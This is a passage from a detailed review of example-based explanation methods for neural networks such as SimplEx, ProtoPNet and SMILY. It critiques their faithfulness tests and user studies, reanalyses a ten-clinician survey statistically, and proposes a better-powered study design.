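| SimplEx | Known cases only | A search for the mix closest to the new case, within a corpus that the user supplies | A network with a linear last layer |
| ProtoPNet | New image and training patches | Training, which fixes the prototypes in advance | A special network that includes prototypes |
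| Feature activation maps | New image and nearest training images | Nearest-neighbour search by contributions | Certain convolutional networks |
| Latent algorithm | New image and a training image | Search for the closest important cell among 50 neighbours | A convolutional network |
| Superpixel algorithm | New image and a training image | Search for the closest important patch among the neighbours | A network with a linear last layer |
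| Training-feature attribution | Training texts | Influence on the prediction, or latent similarity | A text classifier whose gradients are available |
| Concept Relevance Propagation | New image and reference images | Relevance of one channel for a class | Almost any neural network |

### Tests of faithfulness without users

To test the highlights on the new image, Kenny and colleagues hid the most salient region and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. They also hid everything except that region, in which case a higher score means a better highlight. They compared four highlighting methods with random regions on 500 bird photographs and 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images.

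All the methods beat random regions overall. Class activation mapping, which scores each cell by its activations and their weights for the predicted class, was the most consistent and outperformed feature activation maps. But hiding one region of an ImageNet picture had little effect whichever method chose it, and superpixels did worse than random regions. Kenny and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pictures often contain several objects the network can use, and that hiding a superpixel leaves the object's outline visible. A network can therefore use a highlighted region and still make the same prediction when that region is hidden.

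In their retraining test, they hid the regions of the training images that passed the importance threshold, trained the networks further on these altered images and measured accuracy on intact test images. If the networks had learned from the hidden regions, accuracy should fall further than when random regions are hidden. Hiding every positively scored superpixel lowered accuracy on birds to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% for random regions. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, at 65.7% against 68.4%, although the superpixels covered about two thirds of each image. For the latent algorithm, class activation mapping was significantly better than feature activation maps and random regions for α between 3 and 20.

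These results support the choice of highlighting method and threshold, but they don't test the link between the two boxes. The experiment hid all sufficiently important regions and did not use the closest match to any new image, so an algorithm that paired the new region with a random important region would have done equally well. Kenny and colleagues describe the matched region as the place where the network "learned" the feature, but neither test establishes that. They also advise some caution because retraining produces a different network, which may rely on features that the original did not use.

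Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether their method could recover artifacts (misleading patterns in training data) that earlier researchers had found. Some film reviews on IMDB contain a rating such as "8/10", which a model can use as a shortcut to the reviewer's opinion. They counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words for a review.

The other artifact is word overlap. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another often answer yes when the two share words. HANS, a test set for this weakness, contains pairs such as "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, so highlighting words in the new pair cannot isolate the overlap. Training pairs also contain words that do not overlap, so the test was whether the top word in the retrieved pair appeared in both sentences.

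| How the method finds training texts | How it scores words | Film reviews with a rating in the top five | HANS cases with an overlapping top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Random baseline | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| None (highlights the new text) | Gradients | 64% | – |
| None (highlights the new text) | Integrated Gradients | 78% | – |
| Latent similarity | Gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Latent similarity | Integrated Gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
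| Latent similarity | Word-based classifier | 99% | – |
| Influence | Gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Influence | Integrated Gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Influence | Word-based classifier | 48% | – |

The best versions clearly outperform highlighting the new text alone, but the worst do not. The word-based classifier learns to separate the most relevant training texts from the least relevant, and its result varies from 99% to 48% depending on how those texts are found. Someone looking for an unknown artifact would have no such scores to help them choose a version.

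A high recovery rate also doesn't show that the explanation is right for each review. Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed the ratings in the test reviews to confirm that the model used them. When they replaced each rating with the extreme rating opposite to the reviewer's opinion, 38% of predictions flipped. In the other 62%, the rating may have affected the model's confidence, but it did not decide the label. A method that lists ratings for 99% of reviews correctly finds that the model uses ratings, but it doesn't identify which predictions depended on them.

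Pezeshkpour and colleagues made a more direct check on hate-speech detection, where their method suggested previously unreported artifacts. Masking the word "white" flipped 33.3% of predictions for tweets that contained it, and masking an exclamation mark flipped 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The approach depends on having new texts that exhibit the problem, which they call its biggest caveat.

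Achtibat and colleagues found that a network used a watermark to recognise pictures of safes. They zeroed up to 20 of the inner channels that responded to the watermark, one after another, and recorded how the network's confidence changed. These channels helped the prediction but did not determine it. One of them was also relevant to other classes with watermarked pictures, such as whistles and can openers, and had legitimate uses in detecting a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. The test confirms that the channels affected the output, but it covers only one picture.

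### Why close regions can look unrelated

All of these methods except Concept Relevance Propagation can choose examples by distance in a latent space, and people may not see the resemblance. Training a network to separate classes doesn't encourage it to encode properties that don't help with that task. If it encodes texture but discards colour and shape, its representations of a bird's spotted breast and a patch of spotted leaves can be almost the same. The match then reflects what the network encodes, even though a person sees a bird and a plant.

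ProtoTree, a network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to matches between parts of a bird photograph and prototypes that may look quite different to a person. This example comes from *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models. Changes to an image that people would dismiss as irrelevant can also alter the match. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, misled ProtoPNet's matching with specially crafted noise and with JPEG compression artefacts.

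A box can also be in the wrong place. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring cells, so by the last layer a cell over the bird's head may carry information from its body or the background. ProtoPNet draws the box as if the cell encoded only the part of the photograph beneath it. Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark that alters the background and measures whether the prototype's score changes, which would show that the network relied on something outside the box.

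These two failures need different fixes. A misplaced box misinforms the user, so the method must locate the region better. When the box is accurate but the network matched on texture, the user cannot interpret the match, and a more natural-looking example could make this worse by hiding what the network used. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property at a time, as Nauta and colleagues did with hue. Another approach is to show several patches for each prototype, but users must still work out what the patches have in common. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) looks for prototypes that respond to several dissimilar groups of patches and splits each of these prototypes into separate concepts.

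Prototypes are most informative when the feature is a distinct object. Elhadri and colleagues show a prototype from a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. It is a coloured patch that appears only in pictures of benign lesions, and a user who sees it can recognise the shortcut without knowing how the similarity score works.

Researchers still seldom ask people to judge the matches. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) searched 1,102 papers for work on twin systems and called user evaluation a "much-ignored" issue. Elhadri and colleagues likewise found that researchers rarely test part-prototype models with domain experts, because of the cost.

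*Engram Memory Network* (2026) also cites feasibility as its reason for replacing human judges with LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures of visual similarity designed to agree with human perception. Across five datasets, its prototypes were on average 17% closer to the new images than those of the best earlier method. This is reasonable evidence that the pairs look more alike, but it doesn't show that the network relied on what makes them look alike, or that a user could tell what that was.

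## The survey of ten clinicians and what its numbers can support

SimplEx is one of the few such methods that its developers have shown to domain experts. Crabbé and colleagues asked ten clinicians about the explanation of Joe's predicted death, and nine of the ten agreed that it is important to know which features make two patients similar. They write in their introduction that the survey "supports the significance of our contribution". The survey suggests that clinicians like the idea of highlighted features. But Crabbé and colleagues didn't ask the clinicians to work out what a network relied on, so the survey doesn't show whether highlighting helps them do that.

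### One explanation and five statements

All ten clinicians saw the same explanation. It related Joe to Bill (66%), who died of his cancer, and Max (34%), who survived, and scored each of the two men's features. The researchers pointed out the parts of the explanation one at a time and asked the clinicians how far they agreed with five statements about it. The scale ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

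| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed | Conclusion in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights are important | 6 (1 strongly) | 1 | 3 (1 strongly) | The majority found the weights important |
| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 (3 strongly) | 3 | 2 (both strongly) | Most found that equal weights hide valuable information |
| It is important to know which feature makes two patients more or less similar | 9 (5 strongly) | 0 | 1 | The feature scores are a crucial part of the explanation |
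| It is important that clinicians can choose the patients used for comparison | 4 (1 strongly) | 1 | 5 (3 strongly) | Clinicians are more divided on this |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, Joe's predicted death would be in doubt | 6 (2 strongly) | 1 | 3 (2 strongly) | For the majority, SimplEx's explanations affect their confidence in the prediction |

Some of these conclusions are stronger than the counts support. Five out of ten is half, so "most" is accurate only if the three neutral clinicians are excluded. The clinicians said that knowing the features was important, but the paper describes this as a "crucial" part of SimplEx.

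The conclusion about confidence is the least secure because the statement was hypothetical. Bill did die of his cancer, so the clinicians were guessing how they would react to a different explanation. Crabbé and colleagues did not measure anyone's confidence in the prediction before and after seeing the real explanation.

Kenny and colleagues dismiss the survey as "really just a pilot", with ten participants, no significance testing and no control. Readers can still run significance tests on the published counts, but adding a control would require a new survey.

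### The missing statistics

None of the p-values, intervals or power figures below comes from the paper. They are new calculations from its counts.

A sign test suits these answers. It ignores the neutral answers and assumes that each remaining clinician was as likely to agree as to disagree. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. For the statement about features, the ten answers have 1,024 equally likely patterns. Eleven have at least nine agreements and another eleven have at least nine disagreements, so the p-value is 22 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.02.

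The table also gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all clinicians who would agree, with neutral answers counted as not agreeing.

| Subject of the statement | Agreed to disagreed | p-value | 95% interval for the share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the weights | 6 to 3 | 0.51 | 26% to 88% |
| Equal weights | 5 to 2 | 0.45 | 19% to 81% |
| Features | 9 to 1 | 0.02 | 55% to 99.7% |
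| Choice of patients | 4 to 5 | 1.0 | 12% to 74% |
| Bill's outcome | 6 to 3 | 0.51 | 26% to 88% |

Only the statement about features has a p-value below 0.05, and that p-value of 0.02 needs correcting for the number of statements. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises this one to about 0.11. The result is also fragile, because if one more clinician had disagreed, the split would have been eight to two and the p-value 0.11 even before correction.

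The corrected figure is safer than the uncorrected 0.02, because Crabbé and colleagues do not report naming a main question before they collected data. There is a case for leaving the 0.02 uncorrected, since the statements concern different parts of SimplEx and someone interested only in highlighting would have run a single test. But this argument works best when researchers name their main question in advance, which is one purpose of the pre-registration that Rong and colleagues recommend.

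The intervals are wide, so the ten answers reveal little about other clinicians. The share who would agree about features could be anywhere from just over half to almost everyone. For the weights, it could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, so "the majority" describes these ten people and may not hold for the profession. The intervals also assume that the ten were a random sample of some larger group. The paper doesn't report their specialities or how the researchers found them. If they were, for example, doctors who already worked with the researchers, the uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.

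The high p-values for the other statements do not show that clinicians are indifferent to the weights or to Bill's outcome. With ten answers, a sign test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least nine are on the same side. If 80% of all clinicians agreed with a statement, a sample of ten would reach significance about 38% of the time. After correction for five tests, all ten would have to agree, which would happen 11% of the time. A survey with a single statement would need 20 clinicians to detect an 80% majority four times in five, and nearly 200 to detect a 60% majority as often.

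The counts also cannot establish that clinicians value the highlighted features more than the weights, although nine agreed about the features and six about the weights. The same people answered both statements, so the comparison depends on those who agreed with only one. In the best case for the features, all six who agreed about the weights also agreed about the features, and three more agreed only about the features. Three differences in the same direction give a p-value of 0.25. Only four clinicians agreed about the choice of patients, but even comparing that statement with the one about features gives a p-value of at least 0.06. Each clinician's exact scores might show a clearer difference between the statements, but the paper contains only totals.

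### What no test could repair

The survey had ten participants but only one case. Surveying more clinicians would have narrowed the intervals without showing whether opinions would be the same for another patient. The explanation for Joe was also unusually simple. It used two comparison patients with opposite outcomes and eight features each, which gave 16 scores. In the accuracy tests, SimplEx needed about five corpus cases for its best results, which would mean 40 scores.

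The records may also have distracted the clinicians. Crabbé and colleagues left the Gleason scores out of the figures in their main paper because some records break the medical rule that links these scores to the grade. They kept the scores in three appendix figures, including the one for the survey, and note that not every patient in these figures follows the rule. A clinician who saw a contradictory record might have trusted the whole explanation less, for reasons unrelated to SimplEx.

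None of the clinicians saw Bill and Max without feature scores, or Joe's record with ordinary highlights and no comparison patients, so the survey can't show what combining comparison patients with feature scores added. The statement about equal weights came closest to a comparison, because the clinicians saw a version of Joe's explanation that gave both patients the same weight. But they all saw SimplEx's version first, and they only gave an opinion on whether the equal-weight version lost information, without having to use either version.

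The statement about Bill's outcome also needed a control, because clinicians who know how few men with prostate cancer die of it could doubt the prediction that Joe would die of his, whatever had happened to Bill. In the original American records, 93.8% of the men survived or died of something else, but Crabbé and colleagues trained and tested the network on a balanced subset in which half had died of prostate cancer. Suppose the network is right for 85% of the men who die of the disease and 85% of those who do not. Among 1,000 men from the original records, it would correctly predict about 53 deaths and wrongly predict about 141, so only 27% of its predictions of death would be right.

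The paper also doesn't say what happened to Joe, so even a measured change in confidence could not have been evidence for or against the explanation.

Another problem is that agreement favoured SimplEx in all five statements. People tend to agree with researchers' statements, so questionnaires often reverse some of the items. One could have read, "Bill's and Max's records would tell me just as much without the scores." The other four statements give a rough idea of how readily these clinicians agreed. Leaving out neutral answers, they agreed 21 times out of 34, or 62%. At that rate, nine or more out of ten would agree with a statement about 6% of the time. The features probably did appeal to them more than the average statement did, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison with a coin toss suggests.

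The statement about features was also easy to accept without thinking about the network. Its full wording was "Knowing which feature increases the similarity/discrepancy between two patients is important". Doctors compare patients as part of their work, so a clinician who had never seen SimplEx could agree with it.

The scale was lopsided in the opposite direction. With neutral at 3, there were two ways to agree and three ways to disagree, so someone choosing numbers at random would disagree more often than agree. This makes the nine agreements harder to dismiss, but it also makes average scores difficult to interpret. If "strongly" means 0 or 5 and ordinary agreement means 4, the average for the weights was between 3.0 and 3.2, which is roughly neutral by the label but above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. A clinician who forgot the label and chose 3 to express mild approval would have been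 counted as neutral.

The researchers may also have influenced the answers, since they guided the clinicians through the explanation. Rong and colleagues warn that researchers' words and behaviour can reveal the answers they hope for, and advise preparing a script to prevent this. The paper reporting the survey does not mention a script or identify who ran the sessions.

The clinicians said that knowing the features matters, but nobody tested whether they could name the features the network used. This is the survey's most important gap. The researchers could have asked the clinicians which entry in Joe's record the prediction depended on, then checked their answers against the network. The question would have been hard, because SimplEx does not score Joe's own features. A clinician could have wrongly assumed that the network relied on Bill's highest-scoring feature and still strongly agreed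 that knowing the features matters.

Opinions given before people use an explanation may also be too favourable. Rong and colleagues describe research in which people's ratings of their own understanding consistently fell after they had to apply it. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The clinicians never had to apply what they had learned about the network, so their opinions could still reflect this overconfidence.

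A more recent survey of the same size has a better design but shares this weakness. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians each reviewed three patients with four kinds of explanation. Two came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, and one from LIME. The fourth consisted of statements about, for example, how much lower cholesterol would reduce the risk. The clinicians rated the usefulness of each kind from 1 to 5.

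The survey covered several cases and kinds of explanation, which allows comparison, and the interviews produced specific criticism, including a complaint that LIME's explanations were "too abstract for clinical decisions without additional training". The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But this shows only that they had similar preferences, so they could all prefer an explanation that misled them about the model.

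### The case for a small survey

Crabbé and colleagues call the survey small in scale and say its purpose was to find out whether clinicians were interested in what SimplEx offers. Stated opinions are a suitable measure of that. The researchers also published the wording of every statement and all the counts, including the unfavourable ones, so others can run the missing tests.

Many researchers do less to evaluate explanations with users. Kenny and colleagues note that another study of highlighted image parts did not even report how many users took part. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82. It excluded 84 because they contained no evaluation with users, and another 19 because they left out study details the review needed.

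Clinicians are also hard to recruit. Rong and colleagues mention one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists. They cite an earlier review of 73 sources on experts, most of which had only five to ten experts. By this standard, ten clinicians is normal.

Small surveys can also guide design, which is why Rong and colleagues recommend preliminary studies and expert interviews. The ten clinicians' answers gave a developer reason to keep the feature scores and reconsider the weights. Three of them strongly agreed that equal weights would lose information, and two strongly disagreed. Asking those five for their reasons would probably have been more useful than calculating a p-value.

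This defence fits the appendix better than the introduction, which uses the survey to support the importance of the whole method. The shortage of clinicians also doesn't explain why there was only one case, since showing a second patient to a clinician already recruited takes little extra effort. Kenny and colleagues avoided the shortage by recruiting 163 members of the public for their own controlled study, which used photographs instead of patient records.

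### The smallest study that would answer the question

An adequate study must find out whether clinicians name the feature a network relied on more often with a combined explanation than with either of its parts. That takes three conditions, all of which show the new patient's record and the network's prediction:

- **Examples alone:** the comparison patients and their weights, without feature scores.
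- **Highlights alone:** ordinary feature highlighting on the new patient's record, without comparison patients.
- **Combined explanation:** the comparison patients and their weights, with feature scores.

A fourth condition that shows only the prediction would test whether clinicians do better with any of the explanations than with medical knowledge alone. It is worth including if the clinicians have time, but comparing the combined explanation with its parts does not require it.

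The outcome is the share of patients for whom the clinician names the right feature. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), a study of cancer risk explanations, has a useful scoring rule. If a participant named several features as most important, the researchers marked the answer correct if the first one had the strongest contribution. However, the explanations gave each feature's contribution as a percentage, so a correct answer may show only that the participant read the explanation correctly. The SimplEx study has to take the right answer from the network instead.

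The researchers can find the feature the model relied on by changing one feature at a time and keeping only patients for whom exactly one feature reverses the prediction when changed. The grade and the two Gleason scores should count as one feature because they are linked. That leaves six possible answers, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

However, clinicians will choose features that matter in prostate cancer rather than guess at random. So for about half of the patients, the decisive feature should be one that clinicians would not expect. To identify these patients, a few clinicians outside the main study can guess the decisive feature without seeing an explanation.

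Before recruiting anyone else, the researchers should count how often SimplEx's highest score falls on the decisive feature. If it does so for only half the patients, clinicians who follow the scores will be wrong about the other half, and the study will mostly measure SimplEx's errors. Rong and colleagues call for checks of this kind and say most current user studies lack a thorough one.

The number of clinicians depends mainly on how many patients each one judges. If each judged a single patient, three conditions would need more than 300 clinicians to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in correct answers. That is unrealistic, so the study should use a within-subject design. Suppose that each clinician judges 24 patients, eight in each condition. The researchers calculate the difference between each clinician's scores in two conditions and test whether the average difference is zero. The approximate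 number needed is:

clinicians = (2.24 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

The value 2.24 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.025, which allows for two comparisons (the combined explanation against each of its parts). The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The gain to be detected, d, is 0.20, and s² is the variance of the differences.

This variance has two sources. With only eight patients in each condition, a clinician's scores depend partly on luck, which contributes (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 8, or 0.0575. Some clinicians will also benefit more than others. If the true benefit has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that adds 0.15², or 0.0225. The total is 0.08, for which the formula gives 19 clinicians. The formula gives a slightly low number when samples are small, and correcting for this raises the number to 22.

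Rounding up to 24 makes three equal groups of eight. The 24 patients also form three sets, and each group sees a different set in each condition. Every patient then appears in every condition, so an easy set cannot make one kind of explanation look better. The order of the conditions should vary too.

The estimate of 22 is sensitive to its assumptions. If the benefit varies twice as much between clinicians, the study needs 38. If the true gain is 10 percentage points instead of 20, it needs about 82. A small preliminary study could show how much the benefit varies between clinicians before the researchers choose a sample size.

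Even ten clinicians could have produced a useful result if the survey had compared only two conditions, examples with and without feature scores, with 12 patients in each. Under the original assumptions, that design would have had about a 63% chance of detecting a 20-point gain. This is below the usual target but much higher than the chance of about one in six with 40 clinicians who judge one patient each.

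One weakness of this design is that a clinician who learns from the highlights that the network often relies on treatment may use this knowledge later, when there are no highlights. This would make the conditions look more alike than they are. Training a separate network for each set of patients would reduce this problem. It would also show whether the result holds for more than one network, although three networks trained on prostate records would still provide little evidence about photographs or text.

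Medical students would be easier to recruit, and *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* aimed for at least 50 of them from British universities. But students may have weaker expectations about prostate cancer, and such expectations are among the things most likely to mislead a specialist. At least some participants should therefore be specialists if the explanations are meant for them.

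The clinicians should still rate each kind of explanation after using it. The researchers could then check whether those who rate the highlighted features as important are better at naming the feature the network used.

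## Whether users need to choose the examples themselves

The available studies don't show that users need to choose the examples themselves. When people could steer the choice, they usually liked the control but didn't become measurably more accurate. SimplEx lets the user choose the corpus of examples, and Crabbé and colleagues present this freedom as one of the method's main advances. A doctor can learn more from a corpus that resembles her patients, but someone else can put it together for her.

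### Two reasons for a chosen corpus

The first reason Crabbé and colleagues give is that users cannot always see a model's training set, which some methods, such as the representer theorem, need. Both prostate cancer datasets in the paper are private. SimplEx avoids the problem because it can use any cases that the network can encode. This is a good reason not to require the training set, but it doesn't show that each doctor should choose her own cases, because a hospital could supply one corpus of its own patients to all its doctors.

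The second reason is that a doctor might want to understand a risk model through patients she knows. This is plausible, but her knowledge of those patients could mislead her. A doctor who treated Bill remembers much more about him than the eight entries in his record. If she recalls that he missed appointments, and Joe does too, she may think the network groups the two men together for that reason, although it has no information about appointments. Her memories may help her judge Joe's prognosis while making it harder for her to tell what the network relied on.

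### One patient, two corpora

Crabbé and colleagues illustrate the value of choosing the examples with two imagined doctors, one American and one British. Both use a network trained on American patients, and each has a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country. The British patients are generally older, with cancer at an earlier stage. The doctors know the network's prediction and the actual outcome for every patient in their corpus, and they want to use SimplEx to anticipate wrong predictions.

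The paper describes two British patients for whom the network was wrong. For one of them, both corpora give reason to doubt the prediction, because the network also misclassified most of the patients in each mix. For the other, the American doctor sees patients with very similar features, all correctly classified, and has no reason to doubt the prediction. The British doctor has good reason to doubt it, because she sees that the network was wrong about the patient with the most weight in her mix.

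The example shows that the source of the corpus can matter. The British corpus was more useful because it contained the outcomes of British patients, which the network had not learned from. But no doctor had personally picked the examples in either corpus. Crabbé and colleagues say that only the British corpus really matters for a British patient. If so, a simple rule could select it, and leaving the choice to the doctor would add the risk that she picks the wrong one.

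Two misclassified patients also cannot show how often the warning would be false. Suppose the network is wrong about 15% of British patients. Suppose also that the patient with the most weight is one the network got wrong for 40% of the new patients it misclassifies and 15% of those it classifies correctly. Among 1,000 new patients, the doctor would see about 188 warnings, of which only 60 would be justified, and would get no warning for the other 90 errors. Crabbé and colleagues could have counted the actual warnings, since their British dataset had 2,000 patients and the corpus used only half of them.

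### What the clinicians' answers mean

The survey's fourth statement was that it is "important for the clinician to be able to choose the patients" in the corpus. Four clinicians agreed, one was neutral and five disagreed, three of them strongly.

None of the clinicians chose a corpus, and the researchers did not compare results with and without choice, so the clinicians' answers don't show whether choosing helps. A clinician might disagree because choosing takes time, because she distrusts hand-picked comparisons or because she expects a good default, even if choosing would improve her understanding. The four who agreed may want control over the tool without being able to use it well.

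### The costs of choosing

In response to the divided answers, Crabbé and colleagues say that the freedom to choose examples "comes at no cost", because a clinician who doesn't want to choose can use a sample of the training data. Changing the corpus doesn't require retraining the network. But users can't sample a closed training set, and closed training sets were the first reason for allowing choice. Choosing a corpus also has three possible drawbacks, and users can detect only some of them from the residual, which measures how far the mix of examples is from the new case.

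**Poor fit.** Adding a case to a corpus can only enlarge the set of points that its mixes can reach. Removing cases can therefore never improve the fit:

if corpus S is part of corpus C, then residual with S ≥ residual with C

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the new case at (0.8, 0.4) had a residual of 0.14 when the corpus contained A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). A doctor who knows only A gets a residual of 0.45, although A now has 100% of the weight. Users can recognize the worse fit from the residual only if they know what a normal value is. Crabbé and colleagues use the residual to rank patients and do not propose a cut-off.

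**Missing warnings.** Suppose the network predicts death for Joe and survival for everyone in the doctor's corpus. Because the last layer is linear, any mix of those patients also gets a prediction of survival, so it can't reproduce Joe's. If Joe's score for death is 2 points above his score for survival, and each corpus patient's score for death is at least 1 point below their score for survival, the mix gets Joe's difference wrong by at least 3 points. This error is at most a constant times the residual, so the residual can't be close to zero.

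But the residual cannot reveal that patients are missing if they differ from those in the corpus only in their outcomes. SimplEx calculates the weights and the residual from latent representations, not from true outcomes. If the doctor replaces a patient whom the network got wrong with one who has the same latent representation but whom it got right, neither the weights nor the residual will change, and she will have no way to notice that she has lost the warning. She could do this by accident if she built her corpus from men who still attend her clinic, because she would leave out those who died, including any whom the network expected to survive.

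Doctors who use different corpora can get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In the earlier example of a network that adds up stage and PSA, SimplEx highlighted Bill's stage even though Joe's risk came from his high PSA. If another doctor's corpus contained a man with the same stage and PSA as Joe, as it might, SimplEx would highlight PSA instead. Both explanations have a residual of zero, but only the second highlights the entry that raised Joe's risk.

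Disagreement can be useful if the doctors see both explanations, as the British patient's case shows. A doctor who sees only the explanation from her own corpus doesn't get this benefit. Also showing her an explanation from a fixed, representative corpus would help with all three problems, though it would give her more to read.

### Letting an algorithm choose

An algorithm can choose examples for a purpose other than finding the closest match. Bayesian teaching, for instance, selects examples that are likely to lead a learner to the model's conclusion. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* instead looks for typical members of the predicted class, to help people who don't know the subject. Its method has six steps:

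1. For 1,000 training images of each class, LIME finds the patches that matter most to the network.
2. The method keeps patches that recur across images and turns them into masks.
3. SAGE, which estimates a feature's importance across a dataset, identifies masks that have little effect on the network's confidence, and the method discards them.
4. Clustering removes masks that are nearly the same, leaving at most seven.
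5. The method builds a prototype of each class from the median value of every pixel.
6. It ranks the training images of the predicted class by how closely they match the prototype inside the masks, and shows the user the best three.

With equal weight for every mask, the ranking score is:

score(N) = Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N is a training image, P is the prototype, Mᵢ is a mask and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. Lower scores are better. The formula does not include the new image, so if the ranking covers the whole class, as the paper describes, all new images with the same predicted label will get the same three examples.

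The paper tested the method on handwritten digits in Kannada, a South Indian script. Its 98 participants were native English speakers recruited online. Each judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, with the help of three training images. About half of the participants, selected at random, saw images chosen by the new method, and the others saw nearest neighbours from a twin system.

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided selection |
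|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right predictions, from 1 to 5 | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average rating of wrong predictions, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Predictions judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Predictions judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per prediction | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The new method lowered ratings of wrong predictions without lowering ratings of right ones, and this difference in effect was significant (p = 0.003). Participants gave about two more correct answers out of 36, a modest gain in judgment. They did not find the new explanations significantly more helpful, and their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

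This study is better evidence than the clinicians' opinions because it had a control group and scored the answers. It shows that the choice of examples can matter even when users don't make it. It also shows that the nearest examples aren't always the most useful, since those chosen by the new method were farther from the new image on average. But the test used only clean, centred digits, and no group chose its own examples.

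The study also doesn't show that participants learned what the network relied on. They saw whole images without the masks. Someone who sees three typical fours can tell that a new digit doesn't look like a four, regardless of which pixels the network used.

### Letting users steer the search

Users can also influence the choice without making it all themselves. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested this with SMILY, a prototype that searches for tissue images from earlier patients. A network encodes each image as 128 numbers, and SMILY shows about 15 of the nearest images at a time. A pathologist can then refine the search by cropping the region that interests her, marking results she wants more of, or moving a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands.

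To create the sliders, two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained each concept. A simple classifier then found the direction in the latent space that separates images with the concept from images without it. Moving the slider by 0.5 adds half of this direction to the query:

new query = old query + 0.5 × concept direction

The sliders worked as intended. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from the refined search rated the presence of the chosen concept at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.6 for the unrefined results.

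In the main study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images that had previously received conflicting diagnoses. They used SMILY for three and an ordinary ranked list for the other three. They rated SMILY's examples as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and reported less effort with it. They also trusted SMILY more, and all 12 preferred it. Their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools (p = 0.55).

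That result doesn't rule out a large benefit or a large harm, because there were only 36 diagnoses with each interface. Even if all the diagnoses were independent, accuracy would have to rise from about 50% to 80% for a study of that size to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cai and colleagues say that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

SMILY does not make a diagnosis, so the pathologists had no prediction to explain, but they still used the tools to investigate the search algorithm. When it returned surprising images, some guessed which part of the tissue was responsible, and one wanted to cut out a gland to test the idea. Such a test is close to the definition of model reliance, which is based on what happens when one feature changes. Nobody checked whether the pathologists' theories were right, but their behaviour suggests that users may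 learn more about a model by controlling the input than by controlling the corpus.

Cai and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias. Pathologists often felt reassured when more of the similar images had the diagnosis they suspected, although their own refinements could have caused the increase. One worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation" into the search. The system could point out refinements that the user has not tried, or alert her when the evidence for another diagnosis grows. The pathologists who helped design SMILY wanted to see the most similar images from each competing diagnosis as a safeguard. A corpus for SimplEx could likewise always include patients with each outcome and some whose outcomes the network predicted incorrectly.

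*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested steering with a bird classifier. The classifier shows five training photographs of the predicted species and marks the patches that match the new photograph, so this is a combined explanation. In the interactive version, users could select which patches of the new photograph the classifier should compare, then see a new prediction and new examples. Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the original prediction. The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

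Users were right 72.7% of the time with the fixed explanation and 73.6% with the interactive one. When the model's prediction was wrong, they were right 60.1% and 59.4% of the time, respectively. Neither version helped people much in rejecting errors. The decisions came in 70 batches of 20. Treating the batches as independent gives a 95% interval of about −5 to +6.5 percentage points for the overall effect of steering. The true interval is probably wider, because some people completed several batches. A large benefit for this task is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

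Users who steered the classifier were sometimes too confident in its wrong answers. When the classifier kept a wrong answer after users redirected it, they rejected that answer only 52.6% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% when the answer changed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a repeated prediction makes users more confident, but the photographs in these cases may just have been harder. Choosing a corpus for SimplEx also differs from steering in this study because it never changes the prediction.

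In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), giving people control also made no significant difference to how well they said they understood the model. Twenty-four participants tried fixed and interactive mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. A slider let them hide the less important prototypes, and half said this kind of filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. Another version let them edit the bird and watch the prediction and explanation change. Half found this overwhelming, but six used it to correct their reading of an explanation that had confused them.

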